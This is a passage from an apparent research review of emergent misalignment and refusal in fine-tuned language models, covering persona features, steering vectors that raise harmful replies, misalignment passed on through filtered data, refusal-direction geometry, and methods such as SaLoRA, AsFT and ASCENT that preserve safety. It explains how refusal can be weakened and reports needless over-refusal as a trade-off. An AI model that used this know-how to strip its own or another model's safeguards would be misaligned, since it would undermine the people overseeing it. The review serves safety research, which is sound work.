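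Some of the best evidence for this account comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to look for features that became more active in GPT-4o after training on bad advice. One of these corresponded to a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

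The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the loss of safety training can't be the only cause. Reinforcement learning produced it too, in a different model that received only a score for each of its own answers, with higher scores for bad advice. A score carries much less information than a written example, which suggests that the model could already produce the broad behaviour and training only had to make it more likely.

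Drake and Eberstadt looked for a similar direction in Qwen2.5-32B. Fine-tuning the instruction-tuned models on code moved their internal activity back towards that of the raw pretrained model, to a similar degree whether the code was secure or insecure. Only LoRA training on insecure code also moved it towards the direction associated with misaligned answers. When they added this direction to a different model from the same pretrained family, 2.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing that model's own direction cut the rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%.

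Half of the misalignment remained, however, and other results are also evidence against a single "bad character" that training switches on. The directions for bad code and bad medical advice had a similarity of 0.27, where 1 means identical. The other five pairs among the four kinds of bad data scored between 0.03 and 0.12, while repeated runs on insecure code scored 0.75 to 0.84 with each other. On a 7-billion-parameter model, steering away from the misaligned direction during training on bad medical advice raised misalignment from 24% to 50%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated by pushing harder in that direction.

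Their rank results are also hard to reconcile with the account. If a small module learns the broad shortcut because it lacks the capacity for a narrow solution, misalignment should fall as rank rises, and it did. But the rank-1 module wrote insecure code only 1.4% of the time, so it had barely learned the task that the shortcut was supposed to solve.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that some features become less active during this training, and that reactivating some of them realigns the model. Misalignment may therefore involve losing part of the usual assistant character as well as gaining a bad one. A post on the forum LessWrong about *persona corruption and role miscasting* distinguishes two possibilities. Training might worsen every role the model plays, or it might make more situations trigger a "bad person" role. Giving the model a clear,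 harmless role might prevent much of the bad behaviour in the second case, but would not in the first.

### Where misalignment spreads, and whether retraining removes it

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested how the subject and task of the training data affect the spread of misalignment. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) to make twelve datasets, each with 4,100 training prompts before they removed near-duplicates. Every prompt had a good answer and a bad one. They trained LoRA modules on the bad answers from one dataset at a time and tested each model on all twelve.

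Misalignment usually spread more easily to a new subject than to a new task. A module trained on bad medical tutoring, for instance, would affect tutoring in finance more than critiques of medical text. Advice and tutoring affected each other strongly, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do. Misalignment rates were also higher for prompts that left more room for an answer that was both coherent and harmful. A developer looking for side effects should therefore start by testing the trained task on unfamiliar subjects.

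Askin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small model they trained from scratch on artificial sequences. Misalignment spread further when it started from tasks the model had learned well.

Retraining depended less on the choice of dataset, as good answers from almost any of the twelve brought misalignment close to zero, even when neither the subject nor the task matched the bad data. Wang and colleagues similarly found that 200 benign examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

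Rao and colleagues tested whether this recovery lasts. They trained rank-1 and rank-32 modules on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three phases, using financial advice that was either bad, then good, then bad, or good, then bad, then good. In the bad-first runs, misalignment rose sharply, then dropped after about 40 good examples. It stayed low even when they returned to bad advice, as if the good examples had made the model resistant.

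But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again. They attribute the rapid recovery largely to the difference in length, although one of their captions still describes the model realigning on the matched data. There is firmer evidence that recovery doesn't protect a model against further bad training. If the module is still separate from the host model, removing it is a more dependable remedy.

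Turner and colleagues had reported an abrupt change in the direction of the module's weights around the time misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues checked whether this change could serve as an early warning. They saw one such change in the first phase, but it didn't coincide with the rise in misalignment, and they saw none in later phases. A developer therefore couldn't rely on this signal to decide when to stop training.

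### Eight behaviours instead of one rate

Domingues and colleagues trained rank-32 modules on thirteen datasets for each of eight models, 104 modules in all. They then measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, dangerous content and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They used 3,202 test items and left out those on the same subject as the training data. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before training and $r'$ the rate afterwards, the score is

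$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

A rise from 20% to 60% therefore scores 0.5, because it is half of the largest possible rise.

Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its wrong answers may reflect lost skill. Qwen3.8-27B uses ordinary attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, and LoRA did not modify the mechanism that replaces attention in the other 48. Its low score may therefore reflect where the module could attach more than the model's resistance to bad data.

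The usual eight questions missed some changes completely. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a score of 0% on these questions, yet discrimination rose by 0.18 on the new scale. Among pairs of modules with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. The largest differences were most often in deception. These results are further evidence against the idea that narrow training gives models a single bad character, although Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once.

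### Added vectors and refusal

A model can give malicious answers to harmless questions and still refuse harmful requests. Rao and colleagues also tested StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and saw no strong effect. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found a strong effect both after LoRA training on insecure code and after a simpler intervention, in which they added vectors derived from the fine-tuned models to the original models' activations without changing any weights. The table shows the share of HEx-PHI requests that received a coherent, harmful reply.

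| Host | Unchanged | LoRA on insecure code | Added vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 28.7% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.3% | 32.7% | 62.0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.7% | 6.7% | 15.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 4.3% | 8.0% | 34.0% |

LoRA training weakened refusal substantially in both Qwen models and only slightly in the other two, so Rao and colleagues' different result may come from their choice of host model or data. The vectors did more harm than the fine-tuning they came from. Vectors from training on secure code had no comparable effect, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

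The exact sizes are less certain. For Qwen3.5-27B on StrongREJECT, Cao and colleagues report 23.3% in their main results but 12.8% at the same nominal strength in a separate test that varied the strength. At the highest strength, harmful replies disappeared only because the model's output became incoherent.

A rank-1 LoRA module can do something similar, because it adds nearly the same vector for every input if $a \cdot x$ is nearly constant. The results therefore fit the earlier calculation that very few parameters could weaken refusal, though Cao and colleagues added vectors at several layers and a single rank-1 module changes only one matrix.

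### What carries over to topic, tone and character

Training on a narrow topic does not seem to cause emergent misalignment when the answers are good. For twelve of their thirteen datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained modules on good answers to the same prompts, and these scored near zero. In Drake and Eberstadt's full fine-tuning runs, good medical advice led to misaligned answers 1% of the time, compared with 22% for bad advice. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, data written by people caused broad misalignment only when the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

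The scores may be near zero partly because the training changed the model so little. Domingues and colleagues trained for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.00001. The LoRA run on Alpaca that raised Llama 2's harmfulness rate to 25% used a learning rate ten times as high.

Training data that look harmless can still make a model misaligned if a misaligned model wrote them. Askin and colleagues had a misaligned version of Llama 3.1 8B answer ordinary prompts, filtered out any bad answers, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The new model gave misaligned answers 57.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original and 83.3% for the model that wrote the data. When the prompts were maths problems, the rate was 25.6%. Reading a generated sentiment or style dataset would therefore not be enough to show that it is safe. Askin and colleagues also found that training misaligned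 models on an aligned model's answers brought them back close to their original behaviour.

Training a model to change its tone is closer to the usual aims of controlled text generation. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer while keeping their content. They trained five instruction-tuned models on the rewritten replies, using LoRA for the four with public weights and OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4o. The warm models refused harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, about as often as before. But their error rate on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories rose by 7.4 percentage points on average.

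The gap widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. For two models trained on the same conversations in a cold style, the change in error rate ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' errors. Written instructions to be warm also increased errors, though less consistently. The side effect is related to the trained style, since a model trained to sound supportive also became more likely to agree with false beliefs.

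Training a model to play a character can weaken refusal. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) reports on 95 models, each trained for a specific role. Their average role-playing score rose from 19.6 to 27.3, while their safety score on AdvBench fell from 98.5 to 74.8. The warm models' scores on the same test set barely changed. One possible reason for the drop is that a standard refusal is out of character for most roles, so training a model to stay in character also makes it less likely to refuse.

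*Beyond Creed* (2026) summarises this work as showing that the risk also varies between characters. It also cites evidence that changing the style of training answers can shift refusal behaviour even when their safety content stays the same. A good result for one persona is therefore weak evidence about another, even with the same host model and training method.

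## Studies of where safety behaviour sits in the weights, and of modules that add it

The evidence suggests that refusal depends on a small part of what the model computes, which makes it easy to change on purpose. If it depended on most of the network, a small update trained for another purpose would probably not affect it. It is harder to establish whether ordinary modules change refusal by accident.

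### How many directions refusal needs

A direction in the space of a model's internal vectors can correspond to a property of the text. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that one direction largely controlled refusal in each chat model tested. Strengthening this direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, and removing it made them refuse far fewer harmful ones.

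Later work complicates this result. *Minionese* (2026) describes Wollschläger and colleagues' finding that families of directions can each control refusal. It also describes evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate mechanisms, so a model may detect that a request is harmful and still answer it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals due to missing abilities or unclear requests. Each kind had its own direction, but the directions shared a common core, and their differences mostly affected the style of the refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that even five dimensions were too few for refusals unrelated to safety in the two models it examines. It is therefore safer to say that a few directions control refusal than that one does, and this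 summary applies best to refusals of harmful requests.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Skin-Deep*, looked for such directions in 21 instruction-tuned models. In the four models they studied most closely, the averages for harmful and harmless prompts were about three standard deviations apart along a single direction, even for prompts not used to find it. But a direction that separates prompts doesn't necessarily control refusal, so they tested several candidate directions in six models. In four of the six, at least one candidate clearly affected refusal, though the effective direction differed between models.

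They also tested whether this geometry predicts how well refusal survives benign fine-tuning, by training rank-8 LoRA modules on 5 to 200 harmless Alpaca examples. Among the hosts that were safe before training, the one with the lowest initial fragility score gave the fewest harmful replies after training on 200 examples. This comparison included at most seven hosts, so such a match would occur by chance at least one time in seven.

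A small target is also easy to miss. If refusal depends on 5 directions out of 4,096, a change in a random direction puts on average only about 0.1% of its squared length into them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this is false reassurance. Training may begin by avoiding the sensitive directions, but the curvature of the training loss can bend its path towards them. Under their conditions, movement into those directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time $t$. The damage to safety grows with the square of that movement, so it is at least proportional to

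$$\lambda\gamma^2t^4,$$

where $\lambda$ is how sensitive safety is to those directions and $\gamma$ is how strongly the curvature pushes towards them. Doubling the training time would multiply this lower bound by 16. However, the theory assumes that the push exists, so it explains how damage could build up without showing that a particular dataset causes it. It also covers only early training and doesn't predict the later recovery that Vishnubhotla and colleagues observed.

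### The last layers and the first token

*When Safety Routing Breaks* locates much of the damage near the model's output. It measures how strongly small changes to the weights affect the probability of a correct reply. Before safety training, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. Adding safety training and then fine-tuning the model on 100 benign examples raised the peak sensitivity in the final layer's feed-forward block 11.2-fold for refusals but only about 1.2-fold for science questions.

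The behaviour changed just as unevenly, with accuracy on science questions falling by about 10% while the harmfulness rate rose from near zero to 85.7% in the worst case. Random training examples did about as much damage as those whose gradients conflicted most with safety, so unusual examples don't explain the change.

To see what had changed, the researchers measured the margin between refusing and complying at each layer, for the first token of the reply. In the safety-trained model, refusal overtook compliance in the late layers. After benign fine-tuning, the refusal signal still rose, but the compliance signal rose earlier and higher. The model still contained information relevant to refusal, but that information no longer determined the first token.

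The first token matters because every later token depends on it. When the researchers made replies start with a fixed refusal phrase, the harmfulness rate halved without any change to the weights. This supports the idea that much of safety training acts on the opening of a reply. It also fits the earlier suggestion that benign data can do harm by teaching the model to start every reply with an answer. But the rate only halved, so the opening can't be the whole explanation.

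LoRA reduced the early damage in these experiments, but its protection weakened as the amount of training data grew. The researchers did the safety training themselves, and a developer's more extensive training might be more durable.

### What LoRA training does to the host's features

In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) studied how LoRA affects the features a host model uses on harmful prompts. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal vectors, at each layer of the original Llama-2-7b-chat. The probes learned to distinguish harmful prompts with safe replies from benign prompts. When the same probes were applied to versions of the model fine-tuned with LoRA at several ranks, their accuracy dropped by more than 10% at every layer.

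An old probe can fail even if the model still contains the information, because the features may have moved to directions the probe doesn't measure. The surviving refusal signal in *When Safety Routing Breaks* makes this plausible. Moving the features could still weaken refusal, because the host's frozen matrices were trained to use them in their old directions. Training new probes on the fine-tuned models would show whether the features had moved or disappeared.

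Li and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why benign data would disturb safety. Let $X$ be a layer's inputs on benign prompts, $Y$ its outputs, $\mathcal{L}$ the training loss and $W_s$ the part of the weights that responds most to harmful prompts. The gradient for the update is $G = (\nabla_Y\mathcal{L})X^\top$, which gives

$$W_sG^\top = W_sX\,(\nabla_Y\mathcal{L})^\top.$$

If benign prompts also activate the safety weights, $W_sX$ is not zero and the gradient will usually overlap with them. Li and colleagues give a lower bound on this overlap, but it depends on the smallest singular value of $\nabla_Y\mathcal{L}$. If a batch contains more tokens than the layer has outputs (often 4,096 in this model), the relevant singular value is zero and the bound no longer guarantees any overlap. The overlap can also be positive or negative, so the proposition alone doesn't show that training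 weakens refusal rather than strengthening it.

### Adding refusal to reasoning models

If refusal needs only a few directions, a small module should be able to add it. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tested this on three models (7, 8 and 14 billion parameters) that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Teaching such models to refuse often makes them worse at reasoning, an effect known as the "safety tax".

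Training on harmful requests paired with refusals made the models similarly safe on StrongREJECT and BeaverTails, whether it used full fine-tuning or LoRA. Full fine-tuning lowered scores on maths, science and coding tests, while LoRA kept them close to the original models' scores. With LoRA, scores dropped slightly in some cases, such as the 14-billion-parameter model on coding, and the smallest model improved.

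The main experiments used rank-1 modules on the feed-forward blocks. On the largest model, rank 1 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on a maths competition and close to the best on science questions. Adding modules to the attention matrices made little difference. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman put modules on only 16 of the model's 48 layers, layers 17 to 32 worked better than layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40, and nearly as well as all 48. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reported damage in late layers instead, but the best layers for adding refusal need not be the ones where other training disturbs it.

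Their theory uses a simple linear model that already performs one task and then learns another. The data for the new task contain a little noise in the directions that the old task uses, and the correct answers don't depend on it. Full fine-tuning eventually learns to ignore those directions, which erases the old task. LoRA spends its limited rank on the new task first, and only spare rank erases the old one. If $r$ is the module's rank and $r_{\text{new}}$ is the rank the new task needs, the error on the old task is at most about

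$$C\,\frac{r-r_{\text{new}}}{D_{\text{old}}},$$

where $C$ is the error of a model that knows nothing about the task and $D_{\text{old}}$ is roughly the number of directions over which the old skill is spread. With three ranks to spare, the bound is 2.5% of $C$ if $D_{\text{old}}$ is 118.5, and 19% if it is 15.5.

The theory assumes that the two tasks use orthogonal (perpendicular) directions, so it can't explain why safety and reasoning would be separate in a real model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also warn that their result is specific to reasoning models. When they repeated the experiment on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, LoRA no longer gave a good balance. They suggest this is because following instructions involves fewer directions than reasoning does, but the model was also much smaller than the other three, which could have contributed.

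### Safety as a nearly orthogonal subspace

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, did get good results on instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 4,000 harmful prompts disguised to get past safeguards, each paired with a safe reply. One version of full fine-tuning also used 12,000 general examples. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on WildJailbreak, a set of similar prompts, and accuracy on tests of general knowledge (MMLU) and maths (MATH-500).

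| Host | Training | Attacks succeeding | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.05% | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| | Full, safety data only | 0.05% | 67.22 | 60.4 |
| | Full, mixed data | 16.25% | 68.84 | 61.4 |
| | LoRA, safety data only | 7.80% | 69.47 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.30% | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| | Full, safety data only | 0.05% | 9.34 | 32.6 |
| | Full, mixed data | 15.30% | 63.41 | 42.0 |
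| | LoRA, safety data only | 0.45% | 53.49 | 45.6 |

Full fine-tuning on safety data alone blocked the most attacks but damaged the models, which often refused harmless requests. LoRA blocked nearly as many attacks and reduced the models' general ability much less. Its advantage was smaller with DPO. On Qwen, 29.4% of attacks still succeeded after DPO with LoRA, compared with 16.0% after full fine-tuning on the same data.

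Mou and colleagues explain LoRA's low cost by comparing the directions of the update with the main directions of the original weights. They split each matrix into its principal input directions, ranked by how strongly it acts on them, and keep the top eight from the update ($V_\Delta$) and from the host ($V_0$). The similarity is the largest entry of

$$V_\Delta^\top V_0.$$

An entry of 0 means two directions are orthogonal, and 1 or −1 means they lie along the same line. The similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRA's updates were larger in most layers, but they changed the host model's internal vectors less on harmless prompts and more on attacks.

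A value below 0.1 is not very surprising, because the largest entry for two random sets of eight directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would typically be about 0.04. LoRA's input directions also come from the matrix $A$, which starts out random, so some of the orthogonality may be left over from initialisation. This can't be the full explanation, because LoRA modules trained on finance and code overlapped more with the host's main directions and damaged general ability more.

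Training only on refusals can also make a model refuse many harmless prompts. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which proposes a rival method, includes a LoRA baseline trained on about 700 refusals for each combination of model and harm category. In all but one combination, the resulting model refused at least 30% of harmless prompts.

### A gate that sets the module's strength

*CLEAR* (2026) describes a way to limit needless refusals by varying the strength of a safety module according to the prompt. Before the model replies, a small network called a gate reads the host's internal vectors at three layers and produces a number $g$ between 0 and 1. Each matrix with a LoRA module then computes

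$$h' = (W + g\,\Delta W)\,h.$$

At $g = 0$ the host is unchanged, and at $g = 1$ the module has its full effect. The same value applies to the whole reply.

The gate learns from prompts labelled safe or unsafe, including harmless prompts that look harmful and harmful prompts that look harmless. An extra loss term penalises pairs in which the unsafe prompt doesn't score higher than the safe one by a set margin. The safety module learns only from unsafe prompts paired with safe replies.

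The table compares the methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GSM8K is the set of school maths problems, and the needless refusals are on XSTest's safe prompts.

| Method | HarmBench attack success | Needless refusals | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 32.3% | 2.8% | 75.1% | 66.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.0% | 10.8% | 66.3% | 63.9% |
| LoRA, always on | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7% | 64.2% |
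| CLEAR | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% | 63.6% |

The always-on module did slightly better than the gated one, so the gate doesn't explain the fall from 32.3% to 0.5%. The gate mainly preserved maths ability and reduced needless refusals, but it didn't help on MMLU. On Gemma-2-2B, CLEAR also preserved more maths ability than an always-on module, but needless refusals doubled from 4.8% to 9.6%, compared with 4.4% for the always-on module.

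It is unclear how much the gate contributes on small hosts. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, its average score was only 0.09 higher for unsafe prompts than for safe ones, yet CLEAR cut attack success from 22.5% to 0.25% without lowering the maths score. Either the gate separates maths questions from unsafe prompts better than that gap suggests, or a module that is partly on for every prompt does little harm to this host. Testing an always-on module on the same host would help to settle this, but the Qwen experiments compare CLEAR only with the unmodified models.

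The always-on results also show that LoRA safety training can weaken a model's other abilities. The module lowered Llama 3's GSM8K score by more than eight points, whereas Mou and colleagues' module barely lowered Llama 3.1's score on a harder maths test. The two models were similar, so the difference probably comes mostly from the data and training settings.

### The wording of safety examples

The wording of the training replies can change how much refusal a module adds, even when the requests and safety rules are the same. *Beyond Creed* compares four sets of 130 examples, each with 100 refusals. One set follows a plain list of rules. Another presents the rules as the creed of an assistant with a religious faith. A third, a variant of the second, adds examples in which the assistant reflects on its identity. The fourth is more direct and leaves out the creed and identity language.

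The study trained rank-16 LoRA modules on three instruction-tuned hosts and tested them on 320 HarmBench requests. Before training, the hosts refused an average of 56.0% of requests. After training, the average was 59.4% with the plain rules, 62.7% with the creed, 60.4% with the added identity examples and 75.1% with the direct wording. The direct wording increased refusals the most on all three hosts, by 14.7 to 25.9 percentage points.

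130 examples were enough to raise refusal substantially, but only with one of the wordings. The study doesn't isolate which feature of that wording helped, because the replies differed in tone, directness and references to identity. General knowledge scores were almost the same across the four sets, which the paper presents as evidence against excessive refusal. But multiple-choice tests are a poor check for excessive refusal, and XSTest's safe prompts would have been more informative.

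### Do ordinary modules move the same directions?

Because low-rank updates can add refusal so cheaply, other low-rank updates must be able to weaken it. This doesn't mean that a sentiment or topic module will do so. A safety module's training data reward refusal directly, while a control module affects refusal only if learning its own task happens to move the same directions. If a module changes an internal vector by $\delta$, and later layers read refusal along a direction $w$, the refusal margin changes by roughly

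$$w \cdot \delta = \|w\|\,\|\delta\|\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between them. A large change at right angles to $w$ has almost no immediate effect on refusal, while a small change directly against it could matter a great deal.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for this kind of overlap in the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. They identified the main directions in which the weights had moved during safety training, then measured how much of a later update $\Delta$ lay in them:

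$$\frac{\|P_k\Delta\|^2}{\|\Delta\|^2}.$$

Here $P_k$ keeps only the part of the update in the top $k$ directions. Updates from maths data and from harmful data had about the same share in the safety directions, and neither had more there than in random directions. But the part in the safety directions affected behaviour more than an equally large part elsewhere. It improved maths after maths training and increased harmfulness after harmful training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly affect behaviour in general and are not specific to safety.

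Harmful and harmless prompts also activated overlapping sets of directions inside the model. This is compatible with the clear separation in *Skin-Deep*, because two groups of prompts can vary along the same directions and still have averages that are far apart. The weight results suggest that a maths update overlaps with the safety directions about as much as chance would predict, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that benign training specifically targets safety. Even that much overlap could matter if those directions have unusually large effects.

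Other studies measure movement relative to refusal more directly, but not for trained control modules:

- *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracks the refusal direction during ordinary instruction tuning. It drifted in all three models, most of all early in training. This shows that the direction itself changes, not how far a module pushes along it.
- Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, define a score for the share of a change that lies in the refusal directions. They report that it rises as refusal weakens, but the training data in that analysis were harmful.
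- *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) finds 2.1 to 2.5 times as much movement along the refusal direction as along a random one, also in fine-tuning that targeted safeguards. Since a random direction receives very little of an update, this may still be a small part of the total.

The closest evidence on control comes from steering vectors, like those Cao and colleagues added to their models' activations. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), attacks succeeded more often with vectors that pointed against the refusal direction, such as one for sycophancy, and less often with vectors that pointed along it, as the formula predicts. But a trained module, unlike a steering vector, can respond differently to different prompts, so its average direction may not show what it does on harmful ones.

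No one appears to have published a measurement of this overlap for LoRA modules or prefixes trained to control sentiment, topic or length. A researcher could easily make one by running the same harmful prompts with the module off and on, measuring the change along the host's refusal direction at each layer, and comparing it with the change along random directions. Doing this for many modules would show whether the overlap predicts the change in refusal rate. For prefixes, the test would need both short and long prompts.

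## Trials of methods meant to keep or restore safety

A developer who wants a customised model to keep refusing harmful requests can change the training data, constrain the module during training, or correct it afterwards. Most published remedies work well in the papers that introduce them, but other teams' results are much less consistent. The host models in these trials are instruction-tuned unless stated otherwise.

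### Changing the training data

The simplest remedy is to add some harmful requests, paired with safe replies, to the training set. Training on benign data alone doesn't penalise a module for complying with harmful requests. Bianchi and colleagues found in 2023 that adding about 3% of such examples was enough to make models much safer, though the models also refused some requests needlessly. They were teaching raw pretrained models to follow instructions, so their result shows that a few examples can add refusal but doesn't directly show that they can preserve it in a model that already refuses.

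Later papers use this method as a baseline, not always fairly. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on about 50,000 Alpaca examples. Adding safety examples lowered the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse only from 86.67% to 80%. But the settings they describe imply ten safety examples, or 0.02% of the data, whereas 3% would have been about 1,500. They do say that the method needs more examples when the dataset is large.

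In a smaller test in *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the same host model on 1,000 clean examples of news classification. Safety examples cut the harmfulness rate from 2.4% to 1.6%, as did the more complicated method that the paper proposes.

Work from March 2026 applies the selection to single tokens, so the developer keeps an example but leaves some of its tokens out of the loss. This could plausibly help because much of the damage from benign fine-tuning appears at the first token of the reply. If every training reply opens with "Sure", leaving that word out of the loss removes one way the model learns to open every reply like that. The rest of each reply would still train the model to comply.

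### Protecting directions during training

The previous section described how Li and colleagues traced the loss of safety to changes in the features a model uses on harmful prompts. Their remedy, SaLoRA, stops the module from writing to the main directions of those features:

1. Run the host on about 300 harmful prompts with safe replies, and record the output of every matrix that will get a module.
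2. For each matrix, find the 32 directions that account for most of that output, and make them the columns of a matrix $U$.
3. Compute $C = I - UU^\top$, which removes the part of any vector that lies along those directions.
4. Choose starting values $B_0$ and $A_0$ with the help of the task data, and subtract $CB_0A_0$ from the host's matrix so that the model's behaviour is unchanged at the start.
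5. Train $A$ and $B$ as usual, with $C$ fixed.

The layer then computes

$$h = Wx + C\,(BA - B_0A_0)\,x.$$

Since $U^\top C = 0$, the module cannot add anything along the protected directions for any input, a guarantee that plain LoRA lacks. But this guarantee covers only one matrix at a time. Modules in earlier layers change the input $x$ that later layers receive, so $Wx$ itself can still move along the protected directions.

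The table shows harmfulness rates after one epoch on Alpaca with rank-16 modules.

| Host | Before training | LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 0.0% | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 0.0% | 15.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8% | 82.5% | 31.7% |

Preparation for SaLoRA took about seven minutes, compared with three hours of training. Without its special starting values, SaLoRA did worse than plain LoRA on reasoning tasks.

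These figures may overstate how well the method works. The test prompts were new to the model, but they came from AdvBench, as did the 300 safety prompts. The protected directions could fit AdvBench's style of request better than other styles.

### Staying near the aligned weights

AsFT needs no safety data. It uses the difference between the weights of the instruction-tuned host and those of its raw pretrained version, and treats this difference as the direction of alignment. The training loss becomes

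$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\|C_\perp \Delta W\|^2,$$

where $C_\perp$ keeps only the part of the update $\Delta W$ at right angles to the alignment direction. The module can move freely along that direction and pays a price for moving any other way. Values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10 worked, while larger ones hurt accuracy.

Yang and colleagues support this design with the finding that updates from harmful data are almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.0006. But random directions scored 0.0085, which is also almost perpendicular, because nearly any two directions are almost perpendicular in a space with millions of dimensions. If alignment is a single direction, AsFT penalises practically the whole update, so it is close to an ordinary limit on the update's size.

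That reading would also explain why, in one of their control experiments, penalising movement along the alignment direction did not improve safety. They take this as evidence that the choice of direction matters. But if an update has hardly any component along that direction, the penalty would have little effect. A penalty of equal strength on the whole update would have been a better control.

Most of AsFT's reported gains come from stress tests in which the training data included some harmful examples. On clean data, the improvement was the 0.8 points mentioned above, because plain LoRA had done little damage.

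### Holding a few logits still

Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, constrain the model's output instead of its weights. They pick a few words that are common in refusals ("I", "cannot" and "can't") and penalise any change in the logits of the corresponding tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k}\big(\ell^{\text{host}}_{t,k} - \ell^{\text{module}}_{t,k}\big)^2.$$

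Here $t$ runs over the $T$ positions in a training example and $k$ over the chosen tokens. At each step, the developer runs the batch through the host with and without the module, compares the logits, and updates the module on the combined loss. This makes each step about a third slower. The method needs neither safety data nor the raw pretrained weights.

When Llama-2-7b-chat was trained on Alpaca, constraining "I" alone gave harmfulness rates of 2.9% at rank 16 and 0.0% at rank 32, compared with 23.7% and 31.7% for plain LoRA. The loss on held-out Alpaca examples barely rose, from 0.79 to 0.80–0.81.

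The corresponding gain on Llama 3.1 is probably overstated. Bach and Tran take their baselines from Li and colleagues' SaLoRA paper, but they list plain LoRA at 13.8% and 14.5% instead of that paper's 11.7% and 8.7%. The higher figures match those for PiSSA, a different method, one row down, so this looks like a copying error. The new method's 3.1% and 1.5% would still be a clear improvement over the original LoRA figures.

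It is less clear why the method works. The penalty applies only to benign training text, so its effect on harmful requests depends on generalisation. It also does not hold the refusal margin constant, because a module could leave the refusal token's logit unchanged and still raise the compliant token's.

Bach and Tran also found that constraining randomly chosen tokens made the models safer, though they call the mechanism uncertain. Together with the doubts about AsFT, this suggests that much of the safety gain may come from keeping the tuned model generally close to the original model, whichever tokens or directions the developer picks.

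### Recalibrating as training proceeds

To protect safety, SaLoRA and AsFT both use directions chosen before training starts. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *ASCENT* that these directions may go out of date as the model changes, and that removing every change along them is wasteful because some of those changes make the model safer.

Their method starts from a safety score $S$, the average score that a judge model gives to replies to harmful prompts. They use Llama Guard 3 as the judge and estimate how $S$ depends on each weight matrix. A singular value decomposition splits the resulting gradient into components $u_iv_i^\top$ with strengths $\sigma_i$, and ASCENT keeps the strongest $r$ of them. Training then repeats a cycle:

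1. Make a small update along the kept components, in proportion to their strengths. Among updates of a given size and rank, this one raises the estimated safety score the most.
2. Train on the task for 16 steps. At each step, measure how far the task update $\Delta W$ moves along each component, $c_i = u_i^\top \Delta W v_i$.
3. If $c_i$ is positive or zero, leave it alone. If it is negative, replace it with $c_i/(1+\lambda w_i^2)$, where $w_i$ is the component's relative strength.
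4. Estimate the gradient again and return to the first step.

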